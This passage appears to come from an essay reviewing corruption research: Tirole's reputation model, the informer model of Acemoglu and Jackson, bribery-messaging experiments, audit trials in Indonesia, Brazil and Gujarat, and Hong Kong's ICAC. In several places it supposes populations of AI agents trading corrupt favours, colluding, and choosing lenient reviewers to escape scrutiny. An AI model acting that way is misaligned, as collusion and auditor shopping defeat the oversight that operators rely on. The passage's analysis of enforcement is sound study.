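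A newcomer therefore gets only minor jobs for eight years, whether honest or not. Suppose cheating brings in 3 points a year, a valuable job brings 10 points more than a minor one, and a point next year is worth 0.85 points today. With these values, opportunists would stay honest if clients trusted them. But newcomers must wait eight years for that trust, which makes cheating the better choice, so they cheat too. The number of stained records never falls, and the next year's newcomers also face eight years of suspicion. Corruption continues long after everyone who took part in the original bad year has left.

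Short campaigns fail for the same reason. If the government forces everyone to be honest for one year, newcomers in the following year are still seven years away from being trusted, so they cheat. With these figures, the campaign would have to last at least five years for honesty to be worthwhile afterwards, and even then only if newcomers expected one another to stay honest.

Tirole's result depends heavily on what clients know. If newcomers could prove when they started work, they would not inherit their elders' reputation. If clients nearly always heard about past cheating, they could safely trust contractors with clean records, and the corrupt equilibrium would disappear. In Tirole's version for extortion, though, corruption can last only if firms are likely enough to learn when an official has been lenient. Officials want to be known for refusing service to anyone who does not pay, because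 firms that learn of an official's past leniency will not offer that official a bribe.

Tirole suggests that a firm that has lost its reputation for quality may be able to recover it only by dismissing its whole workforce, including honest workers. An operator could replace a whole population of AI agents much more cheaply, but customers would have to know about the replacement and believe that the new agents were different.

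Later work supports the idea that better incentives may not be enough. *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin 2009) adds random changes in conditions to Tirole's model. It finds that a group with a strong reputation can keep it when conditions worsen, while a group with a poor one may gain nothing when conditions improve. *The Reputation Trap* (Levine 2021) finds a similar trap for a single business, which works hard to keep a good reputation but makes no effort once it has a bad one, because too few people would find out that it had improved. Hauk and Sáez-Martí are more hopeful. In their model, some policies have long-lasting effects because they change how hard parents try to teach honesty.

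### Rules that informers will support

In the worked example, honest agents always had the same chance of reporting a colleague. Real informers can choose to keep quiet, and enforcement depends heavily on them. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) cites a 2014 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which 42.2% of frauds were first detected through tips, compared with 2.2% through law enforcement agencies.

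In their model, each person chooses how far to go in some harmful behaviour, such as evading tax, on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone deals with a partner. People want to be close to both their own preferred level and their partner's, since a careful taxpayer and a heavy evader will find it awkward to keep joint accounts. A law sets an upper limit. People within the limit can report a partner who exceeds it, and the authorities fine the partner and force them down to the limit. People who break the law don't report their partners, because a report would draw attention to their own conduct.

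Now suppose everyone evades tax at a level of 0.5 and the government suddenly sets a limit of 0.1. The law exempts the older generation, so its members could safely report newcomers who still evade at 0.5. But they don't want to, because forcing a newcomer down to 0.1 would make their own dealings harder. Newcomers expect this and ignore the law.

A series of smaller changes can succeed. In a simplified case, people care only about matching their partner and lose the square of the gap between them. The fine is 1, and the government catches 2% of offenders without any informer. Under the sudden limit of 0.1, a newcomer who obeys is 0.4 away from an older partner and loses 0.16, while one who disobeys loses about 0.02. If the limit falls only to 0.4, the gap is 0.1 and obeying loses the newcomer just 0.01, so newcomers obey. They then become the older partners of the next generation, and the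 limit can fall to 0.3. Four such steps achieve full compliance with the limit of 0.1, which would have failed if the government had introduced it at once. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of smoking bans, which began in public places such as restaurants and cinemas and later reached shared and private offices.

This argument for gradual reform applies to people who obey the law as it stands. If many people already break it, Acemoglu and Jackson's model gives more support to a big push. A large enough increase in fines or public enforcement leaves full compliance as the only equilibrium. A small increase reduces the number of offenders, but the remaining offenders break the law more severely because they now expect to meet more extreme partners.

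Higher fines work in Acemoglu and Jackson's model because some people prefer to stay within the limit whatever others do, so there is always someone to report an offence. The 90 corrupt agents have no such members, so no penalty could change their behaviour. A few committed agents, which keep to one behaviour regardless of the others, would fill this role. If nine agents always reported violations, the chance of a report would never fall below 6%, and a penalty of 67 points would end corruption among the rest.

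In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a looser law sometimes works better than a stricter one. Loosening a law slightly can remove the low-compliance equilibrium. An extremely strict law on one matter can also weaken the law on another, because people who break the first become afraid to report violations of the second. An operator who banned every informal exchange between AI agents might therefore receive fewer reports of the serious ones.

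Leniency for past offences can bring informers back. In the model, reporting increases greatly when offenders who report others escape punishment. Che, Chung and Qiao (2017) apply a related idea to political leaders. A leader who has taken bribes has reason to fear that a clean successor might investigate. A corrupt successor is safer, because a serious investigation could expose the successor as well. Immunity from prosecution for former leaders removes this fear but leaves guilty leaders unpunished. In the only equilibrium with immunity, even corrupt leaders are willing to choose clean successors.

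A law's severity may also reveal what lawmakers believe about people. Bénabou and Tirole (2025) conclude in *Laws and Norms* that the law should be softer where it signals how willing people are to contribute to the public good. A harsh crackdown could backfire if people took it as proof that nearly everyone was corrupt.

### Shifts that nobody plans

A population may also leave corruption by chance. Hammond (2000), in *Endogenous Transition Dynamics in Corruption*, simulated 300 citizens and 300 officials who met in random pairs. Both partners gained if both were corrupt. If only one was, the honest partner reported the other, and enough reports led to a short jail term. The simulated people did not know this rule, so they estimated their risk of jail from how many of their ten friends were in jail. They estimated their chance of meeting a corrupt partner from their last five meetings. They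 also differed in how much they valued corrupt gains.

In each run, about 90% of the simulated people were corrupt for most of the time before the shift to honesty. Eventually, several people who had many friends in common happened to go to jail at the same time. Their friends became frightened and turned honest, which led to more reports, more arrests and more frightened friends. Within five to ten rounds everybody was honest, and they stayed that way for thousands of rounds. This happened in all 35 runs, as early as round 11 and as late as round 1,522, and half the runs had shifted by round 169.

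The shift to honesty depended on people having short memories and valuing corrupt gains differently. When people remembered 100 meetings instead of five, only one run in 35 shifted. When they all valued corrupt gains equally, everyone stayed corrupt. Hammond also tried jailing a fixed 0.5% of corrupt people each round, whoever their partners were. There was no shift in 24 of the 35 runs, and in the other 11 only the citizens or only the officials became honest.

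Hammond concludes that corruption which looks stable may not be, and that keeping people uncertain about enforcement may help. The second conclusion is risky, because the simulated people turn honest only by misreading a chance cluster of arrests. The permanence of honesty is also doubtful, because Hammond's formula gives the same expected payoff from honesty and corruption to a person who has met only honest partners and has no friends in jail. The result then depends on how the program breaks ties. AI agents that run on one model and keep long records would be closer to the versions in which corruption lasted. Kupatadze (2013), in *Moving away from corrupt equilibrium*, also sees little chance that most corrupt countries will change from within.

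*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) and *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) study such accidents more generally, using models in which players usually choose their best option but occasionally make a mistake. If enough players err at once, a population with two equilibria crosses its tipping point and settles into the other one. When mistakes are rare, the population spends nearly all its time in the equilibrium that takes more simultaneous mistakes to leave.

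In a group of nine agents that trade favours, suppose each agent does the opposite of what would earn it the most points in one round out of ten. With the 10-point penalty and no audit, an honest group becomes corrupt only if at least four agents make this mistake in the same round, which happens about once in 120 rounds. A corrupt group needs at least seven mistakes to become honest, which happens about once in 330,000 rounds. With a 15-point penalty, an honest group becomes corrupt about once in 15,600 rounds, and a corrupt group becomes honest about once in 1,100. A corrupt group still stays corrupt in an ordinary round under the higher penalty, but in the long run the group is honest most of the time.

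With 90 agents and the 15-point penalty, the population would escape corruption by chance less than once in 100 quadrillion rounds. That calculation assumes the agents make mistakes independently, which AI agents may not do. A change to a shared model or prompt could alter the behaviour of all 90 at once and move them past the tipping point, either into or out of corruption.

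## Experiments on bribery and norms among people

The models assume that people become more willing to be corrupt when they expect others to be. In *Corruption as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Corbacho, Gingerich and colleagues tested this on 4,200 adults in and around San José, Costa Rica, in 2013 and 2014. Interviewers showed a random third of them a flyer with a chart showing that the share of Costa Ricans who had personally witnessed a corrupt act rose from 16% in 2006 to 24% in 2011. Another third saw a flyer about how few assault cases end in prison, and the rest saw nothing. Later in the interview, everyone answered a question about whether they would bribe a police officer to avoid a traffic ticket.

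About 27% of people who saw no flyer were willing to bribe, compared with 35% of those who saw the corruption flyer. The assault flyer had no clear effect, so general bad news about the state probably does not explain the difference.

People often lie about bribery, so the interviewers asked about it in two ways. They first presented two statements, one that the person's mother was born in the last three months of the year and the other that the person would pay the bribe. People said only whether exactly one statement was true, or whether both or neither were. This answer doesn't reveal whether a particular person would pay, but because about 26% of mothers have such birthdays, the researchers could estimate how many people in each group would. At the end of the interview, they asked people directly whether they would pay the bribe.

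The indirect question protects people but gives less precise estimates. On its own, it put willingness to bribe at 21% without a flyer and 27% with the corruption flyer, based on a drop from 64% to 61% in the share answering "both or neither". The effect was statistically significant only when Corbacho and colleagues combined the two questions, which put it at 8 percentage points. It fell to 5 points when they also assumed that people in every group lied at the same rate.

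### Why news of corruption might encourage it

A driver who offers a bribe risks meeting an honest officer, so offering one makes more sense when corrupt officers seem common. The same was true for the taxpayers in Barfort and colleagues' model. News of corruption can therefore lead to more bribe offers even if the officers have not changed. Officers also take a risk when they ask for a bribe, because the driver might report them.

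News of widespread corruption could also make bribery seem normal or make refusing seem pointless. Cheeseman and Peiffer (2021), in *The Curse of Good Intentions*, ran an experiment in Lagos, Nigeria, in which only these two effects could matter, because the bribe always worked and nobody punished it. They told each of 1,200 residents that they and a stranger had $5 each, and that a $1.50 bribe would transfer the stranger's $5 to them. The stranger did not exist. Before the game, most players saw one of five short messages about corruption.

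Among players who saw no message, 41% paid the bribe. A message about how widespread corruption is raised the rate by 13 percentage points, and one about religious leaders condemning corruption raised it by 10 points. Messages about the state government's successes, about fighting corruption locally, and about corruption as theft of people's taxes had no statistically clear effect.

These messages did not change how widespread people said corruption was. Cheeseman and Peiffer think they worked by reminding people of something they already believed. If so, the experiment is evidence that thinking about corruption can encourage it, which is a weaker claim than saying that believing corruption is more widespread encourages it.

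Cheeseman and Peiffer also report that the messages did most harm among the 57% of people with the most pessimistic views of corruption. In this group, the message about widespread corruption and the one about religious leaders each raised bribery by about 20 points. Bergeron-Boutin, Ciobanu and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Replicating Backfire Effects in Anti-Corruption Messaging*. They confirmed the average effects but found the result for pessimists less reliable. It depended on where the line between pessimists and others was drawn. Under the original line, a person could say that corruption among officials was "very common", agree that most people they knew had paid a bribe, and still not count as a pessimist. Cheeseman and Peiffer had also asked these questions after showing the messages, which can bias the comparison.

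### When the messages do not backfire

Three experiments in Ukraine between 2017 and 2021 found no such harm. In the largest, Erlich and Gans-Morse (2023), in *Can Norm-Based Information Campaigns Reduce Corruption?*, asked 7,901 Facebook users whether they would pay a bribe in each of five situations, such as a speeding stop or a long wait at a hospital. People who saw no message would bribe in 1.13 of the five on average. A chart showing that the share of citizens paying bribes had risen from 21% to 37% left this figure almost unchanged. A poster with only the slogan "Keep fighting! Stop corruption" lowered it to 0.91. (Erlich is also one of the authors of the Lagos reanalysis.)

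The chart may have had no effect because Ukrainians learned nothing new from it, in which case the experiment could not test whether beliefs matter. Corbacho and colleagues expected their result to hold mainly where a country's reputation is changing, as Costa Rica's was after prosecutors indicted three former presidents. Ukrainians have long thought their country corrupt. *The Word Is Not Enough* (Gorodnichenko, Sologoub and Fedyk, 2026) reports a trial with more than 7,000 Ukrainians, in which information about the scale of corruption did not change how corrupt they thought the country was.

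The disagreement remains unresolved. Lunghi's *Unraveling the Paradox of Anticorruption Messaging* reports that anticorruption messages also backfired in Honduras during a reform of the tax agency.

If bad news can increase bribery, good news might reduce it. Köbis and colleagues (2019) put up posters in the South African town of Manguzi with the message that fewer people were paying bribes, and reported less bribery in an experimental game while the posters were up. Erlich and Gans-Morse cite the study as evidence that such information reduces corruption, but Cheeseman and Peiffer cite it as finding no effect on willingness to bribe. Because the study covered only one town, any effect could also have come from something else that changed there at the same time.

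Good news about bribery also has to be believable. In Ukraine, only about a quarter of people found a chart of falling bribery credible, compared with nearly two-thirds for a chart of rising bribery. The chart of falling bribery had no effect by itself. Combined with the slogan, it reduced willingness to bribe, and in a separate game with 695 law students the combination cut the share who offered or accepted a bribe from 32% to 25%. But among the Facebook users, the effect had disappeared a week later, except in people who found the chart credible and received it again by email. Erlich and Gans-Morse had not planned this comparison, and people who believe good news may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

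### The bribery game

Playing a repeated game is somewhat closer to living among corrupt people than reading a flyer is, because players learn from how others treat them. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) discusses a game that Muthukrishna and three colleagues ran with 274 people in Canada and published in 2017 as *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*. Baltaji and Varshney later adapted the game for AI agents.

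As in that version, players received 10 points each round and could put them into a common pool. They played in groups of four to seven, and each point in the pool returned either 0.3 or 0.6 points to every member, depending on the group. A leader, chosen at random each round, could spend tax money to fine the others. A weak leader took away one point for each point spent, and a strong leader took away three.

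In the bribery version, players could also offer points to the leader. For each player, the leader then either accepted the offer, imposed a fine or did nothing, so the leader could not fine a player after accepting their bribe. Contributions to the pool fell by 25%, or 1.4 points per round.

This happens because the leader earns 0.3 or 0.6 points from each point a player puts into the pool, but a full point from each point paid as a bribe. A selfish leader therefore does best by fining people who don't pay bribes, even if they contribute generously. Greater power makes this threat more effective, and the odds that a leader accepted a bribe were about twice as high for strong leaders as for weak ones. When returns from the pool were low, strong leaders raised contributions in the game without bribes and lowered them in the game with bribes.

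Muthukrishna and colleagues then tried two kinds of transparency. Under partial transparency, players saw how much the leader had contributed. Under full transparency, they also saw everyone's contributions and bribes, without names, and what the leader did in each case. The table converts the reported effects into points per round.

| Leader and return from the pool | Effect of allowing bribes | Effect of adding partial transparency | Effect of adding full transparency |
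|---|---|---|---|
| Weak leader, low return | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Strong leader, low return | −1.7 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Weak leader, high return | −1.3 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Strong leader, high return | −1.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

Full transparency helped in three of the four settings, and with strong leaders and a low return it nearly offset the harm from bribery. Only partial transparency did harm, and only when leaders were weak and the return was low, by about a third of a point out of ten. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that players in that setting learned that hardly anyone contributed, while the leader was too weak to do anything about it.

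They also suggest that groups with strong leaders and a high return may have several equilibria, and that norms decide which one a group reaches. With weak leaders and a low return, they think bribery and low contributions are the only equilibrium. The problem there would be bad incentives rather than lock-in, and showing people how others behave would not fix it. The experiment did not test this directly, because it did not give the groups different histories.

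### Habits carried from one place to another

Muthukrishna and colleagues scored each player by the perceived corruption of the countries they had lived in. For each standard deviation of extra exposure to corruption, a leader's odds of accepting a bribe were about 1.2 times as high, though the data were also consistent with almost no effect. But leaders whose ancestors came from more corrupt countries were less likely to accept bribes once their own exposure was taken into account. Both results may partly reflect who chooses to emigrate.

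*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) uses parking tickets given to United Nations diplomats in New York as a natural experiment. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let them ignore the fines, and between 1997 and 2002 they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million. Diplomats from more corrupt countries had more unpaid tickets, although all the diplomats parked in the same city and immunity protected them equally.

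Then the city began taking diplomatic licence plates away from offenders, and unpaid violations fell by about 98%. The habits diplomats brought from home had a large effect before this penalty and very little afterwards. Like an outside auditor, the city could enforce the rule however many diplomats broke it. The study therefore shows that past surroundings can shape behaviour under identical rules, but it does not show a population trapped by its own members.

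Gächter and Schulz (2016) compared honesty across 23 countries in *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies*. They asked 2,568 young people to roll a die twice in private and report the first roll. Participants were paid one unit of money per point reported, except that a 6 paid nothing. Nobody could check an individual's report, but honest reports would earn an average of 2.5 units. The average would be about 3.5 if everyone reported the better of their two rolls, and 5 if everyone claimed a 5.

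People from countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud claimed more on average. Few lied as much as they could, and many seem to have bent the rule by reporting the better of two rolls. Gächter and Schulz measured rule-breaking in each country with data from 2003, when the participants were too young to have much influence on the national figures. The participants' own dishonesty is therefore less likely to have caused those figures, but a third factor, such as poverty or schooling, could still have affected both.

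### How strong would the effect have to be?

Beliefs can trap a society in corruption only if, at some level of corruption, a rise of one percentage point in the share of people expected to be corrupt raises the actual share by more than one point. A smaller effect could make people more corrupt, but it would not create a trap.

A weaker response can magnify the effect of a scandal, much as reports magnified the effect of audits on the agents with varied gains. But it cannot keep corruption high after the scandal's direct effect ends.

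In the Costa Rican experiment, news of an 8-point rise in witnessed corruption increased willingness to bribe by 5 to 8 points. It would be misleading to call this a nearly one-for-one effect, because the first figure measures witnessing corruption and the second measures a stated willingness to commit it, which people may not act on. Corbacho and colleagues found that 76% of people remembered what the flyer was about, but recall is not a measure of how much the chart changed their estimates. They also asked only about drivers' willingness, although a bribe requires a willing officer too.

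Even an exact figure from Costa Rica would describe the response at only one level of corruption, and a tipping point depends on how the response changes across many levels. It also depends on whether officials become less likely to be caught as corruption spreads. Experiments that use a message or a game cannot measure that. Trials of audits in working governments come closer, because they change real officials' risk of being caught.

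## Trials of audits and inspectors in government

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface dirt roads in 2003, each typically with about $8,800 of public money. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. After the villages had received their budgets but before they bought any materials, the agency promised a randomly chosen group of them that it would definitely audit their projects.

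Olken measured theft by comparing what each village said it had spent on its road with an estimate of what the road had actually cost. For the estimate, engineers dug holes in the finished roads to see how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost during honest construction.

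About 28% of the money was missing in villages without the promise of an audit and 19% in villages with it. Most of Olken's estimates of the fall are between 7.6 and 9.1 percentage points, though one is 4.8 and not statistically significant.

So much money was still missing because inspections seldom proved theft. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but usually a missing receipt or an irregular tender. Prosecutions were rare, so the main penalty was embarrassment when the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Where the village head faced an election within two years, the share of spending that went missing fell to about 6%. The audit rate in the formal models is the chance of catching a violation. In these villages that chance was far below 100%, even though an inspection was certain.

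Some of the corruption may have changed form. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on an audited road, and the auditors did not check who got the jobs. Olken thinks this was probably favouritism but cannot rule out that relatives were better workers.

Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Attendance at the meetings where officials accounted for the money rose by about 40% when hundreds of invitations were sent out, and some villages also received anonymous comment forms. Missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The invitations reduced theft of wages, probably because workers came to claim their pay, but not theft of materials. The comment forms reduced theft only when schools handed them out. Neighbourhood heads, who handed them out elsewhere, seem to have given them mainly to people who liked the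 project.

### Whether the effect lasts

The Indonesian trial covered a single round of projects. Olken warns that if audits became routine, villages might get to know their auditors and find it easier to bribe them.

Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to check how they spent federal money. By early 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, 14% of them more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with others that the same lottery had picked for the first time. The auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the previously audited municipalities, but no clear difference in ordinary mismanagement. A municipality became eligible again only after at least three more lotteries, so the effect outlasted the auditors' visit.

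A past audit might matter because mayors don't know how many lotteries the government will hold, and being audited makes another audit seem likelier. Audits also raised the chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20%, though from a low level. In a model of mayors and voters that Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, fear of legal punishment accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption. That figure depends on the model, because the direct comparisons are too imprecise to separate this fear from the fear of losing an election.

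Audits affected neighbouring municipalities too. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with a local AM radio station, but had no detectable effect in those without local media. The reduction was probably caused by news of the audits rather than by honesty spreading from town to town.

In Puerto Rico the benefits were less durable. *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians* (Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, 2016) found that corruption was considerably lower in towns whose audits came out before an election, but later audits of the same towns showed no lasting fall. Voters had re-elected mayors who behaved well when it could affect the vote but remained corruptible afterwards. Avis and colleagues point out that mayors in Brazil, unlike those in Puerto Rico, could not anticipate their audits.

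Neighbouring towns also reacted differently in Puerto Rico. *Externalities in Politicians Malfeasance* (2023) estimates that corruption rose by 51% in towns where two-thirds of the neighbouring towns had a timely audit. If corruption in one town encouraged corruption in the next, reducing it in the neighbouring towns should have lowered it in these towns too.

### When the audited choose the auditor

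The auditors in Indonesia and Brazil worked for the central government. Companies usually choose and pay their own private auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied such a market in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit. A private firm visited each factory in the study three times a year, measured its water and air pollution, and reported to the state regulator.

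Factories could shop around for an auditor who would give them a good report, although an auditor could lose its licence for a false report and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. The average price was about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

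The researchers sent engineers to measure the same pollutants in the same places. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% over the limit and 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

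An auditor who started reporting honestly while others kept lying risked losing clients, although Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that a reputation for accuracy could let an auditor charge more. The regulator expected false reports and barely looked at them, so lying carried little risk. With these incentives, the market resembled a high-corruption equilibrium, but the problem was probably the incentives themselves rather than lock-in, because a lenient auditor would have attracted clients even if all its competitors had been honest.

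### Changing who pays

For 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues changed the audit rules for a random half of the 473 eligible factories in two regions. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not audit factories of this type, so they did not compete with the auditors for clients.

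In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed the same.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but some auditors still lied. About 39% of the auditors' soot and dust readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings at the same group of factories.

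Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones. The improvement therefore didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. False reporting also seems to have been more than a habit, because firms stopped it at some factories while continuing it at others.

The factories under the new rules responded by polluting less. Their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and limiting their influence cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

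That pattern matches how the regulator used penalties. Factories that exceeded the limit by less than half faced a closure warning or a power cut in under 10% of cases, while those at more than ten times the limit faced one in over 70%. Honest reports gave factories a reason to clean up only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

### Why the trial cannot isolate one change

Every factory under the new rules got the whole package, so the trial cannot measure how much each part contributed. There were too few factories to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts would do little alone.

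| If this were the only change | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | The old price would not cover the cost of a proper audit |
| Higher pay | Auditors could keep the extra money or pass it back to the factory |
| Repeat readings by the colleges | A reputation for leniency would still attract clients |

Accuracy pay could not be used without the repeat readings, which are needed to measure accuracy. Some evidence suggests that it helped. When it began in the second year, reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling throughout the first year. But every auditor under the new rules switched to accuracy pay at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

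The trial lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues caution that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. AI agents that could choose their own reviewers would have a similar incentive to look for lenient ones, however much the reviewers were rewarded for accuracy.

### A scheme undone from inside

Monitoring did break down in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan. Rural health centres there were closed more than half the time, mostly because salaried nurses had not come to work. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, by Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, describes a 2006 attempt to fix this. A local charity, Seva Mandir, installed tamper-resistant machines that stamped the date and time, and nurses had to use them three times a day. The district's chief health officer announced that a nurse who missed more than half the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each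 absence, and would be suspended after a second such month.

At centres with one nurse, the charity monitored attendance only on Mondays. Researchers made surprise visits to check whether the nurse was there. Between May and October 2006, they found her present on 59% of Mondays at monitored centres and 30% at unmonitored centres. From November to the following June, she was present on 43% of Mondays in both groups.

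The official records showed no rise in absences because nurses accounted for the missing days in other ways. Some reported that their machines had broken, and several machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. Nurses also claimed more "exempt days" for work elsewhere, although the number of official meetings had not risen. Only their supervisors at larger health centres could approve these days, and the supervisors refused to share their own lists of exemptions.

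Banerjee and colleagues think the health officials could not openly reject a scheme that the head of the district wanted, but the nurses were pressing them to end it. Approving excuses satisfied both sides. Patients didn't push back, perhaps because most had already given up on the public clinics. *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, concludes that such schemes quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over the penalties.

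Seva Mandir had more success with teachers at its own schools in the same district. IPA's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India* reports that linking pay to attendance recorded by camera reduced absences. Banerjee and colleagues describe that programme as much more sustained than the one for nurses. A likely reason is that the charity ran the schools itself, so no outside official could excuse a teacher.

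### What made monitoring hold

Monitoring worked best when the people being monitored had no influence over the finding or the penalty. Gujarat's old system failed because factories controlled the auditors' income. Rajasthan's system recorded attendance independently, but the nurses' supervisors could cancel the penalties. Gujarat's new system fixed both problems for the auditors, because the colleges checked their work and a formula set their pay.

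In Gujarat, however, the researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money to pay them. A government that adopted the system would need some other body to do this honestly, which is the difficulty Persson and colleagues raised about corrupt countries. Olken's audits reduced theft in a very corrupt country, but they relied on a national agency whose findings roughly matched those of independent engineers. Auditing every project instead of 4% would take 25 times as many audits, and the agency might become less honest with more opportunities for bribes.

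These trials also cannot show whether a whole country would pass a tipping point. They compare groups of places that share the same courts, national politicians and auditing agencies, so a change in any of those would affect both groups and mostly not show up as a difference between them. A nationwide programme could have a larger effect than a trial suggests if honest officials made corruption riskier for everyone else, or a smaller one if corrupt officials adapted.

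The Rajasthan scheme comes closest to testing whether a temporary intervention can produce lasting improvement. Attendance was much better for six months, but the gain disappeared once the penalties stopped. The scheme never changed the supervisors' incentives, though, and an intervention that did might have had a different result.

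## Countries where corruption fell within a few years

Hong Kong in the 1970s and Georgia after 2003 are the usual examples of whole governments that escaped corruption quickly. Reformers there changed the police, the investigators and, in Georgia, the national leadership, all of which an audit trial leaves in place. The World Bank (2012) concluded that Georgia had turned a vicious cycle into a virtuous one. That description fits a population crossing a tipping point, but sustained enforcement against bribe-takers also reduces corruption.

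### Hong Kong's police

Bribery in the Hong Kong police was an organised business. Kwok recalls in *Successful Anti-Corruption Strategy & International Good Practices* that a taxi driver could buy a label for his cab from a corrupt syndicate and avoid all traffic prosecutions for a month. According to a local saying, you could get on the bus or run alongside it, but you should never stand in front of it. This meant that an officer could take a share of the bribes or look away, but anyone who resisted would get hurt.

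The colony already had a strong law. From 1971, civil servants committed an offence if they owned more than their pay could explain, and it was up to them to account for the money. Prosecutors no longer had to prove what a bribe had bought. But the police enforced this law, including against themselves. In 1973 their anti-corruption office gave Peter Godber, a senior officer in Kowloon, a week to explain his wealth. He used his police pass to get around immigration controls and fled to England. Investigators found bank deposits worth five times his total pay for 20 years of service, according to Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis (2025), in *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?*

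After angry demonstrations and a judge's inquiry, the government set up the Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC) in February 1974. The ICAC was outside the police and the civil service, and its head answered only to the Governor. One department investigated corruption, had powers of arrest and search, and could pursue any other crime it came across. A second looked for procedures that invited bribery, and a third ran campaigns in schools and the media. Johnston (2022), in *It takes a whole society*, argues that the new agency had no credibility until it dealt with Godber. The ICAC brought him back in 1975, and he was sentenced to four years in prison.

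Hong Kong prosecuted between 16 and 74 people a year for corruption before the ICAC was created. *Corruption in the Royal Hong Kong Police Force* (1978), a note by the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, reports that by 1978 the agency's investigations of the police alone had led to more than 260 prosecutions and over 130 convictions.

### The protest and the amnesty

In September 1977 the ICAC arrested 87 police officers in one operation on suspicion of taking money from a drug ring at the Yau Ma Tei fruit market. More than 11,000 of the force's 17,000 members signed a petition against the agency. The ICAC's *The Axe Falls* recounts that on 28 October over 2,000 of them marched to police headquarters, and about 40 then stormed the ICAC's offices, where staff barricaded the doors with furniture. Governor Murray MacLehose seriously considered calling out British troops, according to the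 South China Morning Post.

On 5 November he announced a partial amnesty instead, under which the ICAC would not normally act on offences committed before 1 January 1977. The amnesty did not cover suspects whom investigators had already confronted, people with warrants against them, people who had left Hong Kong, or especially serious crimes. The ICAC dropped 83 investigations, and 55 of the 262 suspects in the fruit market case went free.

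The argument for such an amnesty resembles the argument for immunity in Che and colleagues' model, because officers with old bribes to hide no longer had reason to fight the ICAC. The cut-off date was ten months in the past, so nobody could rush to commit offences before it, and anyone who took a bribe after it still risked prison. A British *Background Note* says that the amnesty separated the militants, most of whom it did not cover, from the rest of the force. Two days later, representatives of all ranks pledged loyalty to their commissioner.

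Officials justified the amnesty by saying that no major corruption syndicates remained in the police, according to the FCO's *Disturbances by police in Hong Kong* (1977). That claim is hard to reconcile with the 1978 note, which reports that about 300 officers were thought to be involved in the fruit market case, although investigators had struggled to show that they formed a single syndicate. The public also learned from the amnesty that a big enough protest could stop an investigation.

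Johnston blames the amnesty for a temporary loss of trust in the ICAC. Reports of corruption to the agency fell from 3,189 in 1974 to 1,234 in 1978, but much of the decline came before the amnesty. In *Corruption and Reforms in Colonial Hong Kong*, Mok lists 1,367 reports for the first half of 1976, 901 for the first half of 1977 and 575 for the first half of 1978. Mok calls the number of reports stable, but this is true only of complaints about other matters, which the ICAC passed on to other departments. The fall in corruption reports could mean that people trusted the agency less or that they met fewer corrupt officials.

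### What changed among the public

Surveys are more informative than complaints, although the first figures date from three years after the ICAC began.

| Survey answer | 1977 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping a government employee for prompt service is an offence | 32% | 72% (1986) |
| Under-the-table kickbacks are normal in business | 38% | 7% (1986) |
| Corruption is very common in Hong Kong | 84% | About 25% (2020) |

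The first two rows come from Hauk and Sáez-Martí and the third from Bris and colleagues. Young people's attitudes changed most. In 1986, 75% of those aged 15 to 24 called corruption a social problem, compared with 54% of those aged 45 to 64, who had grown up before the ICAC existed.

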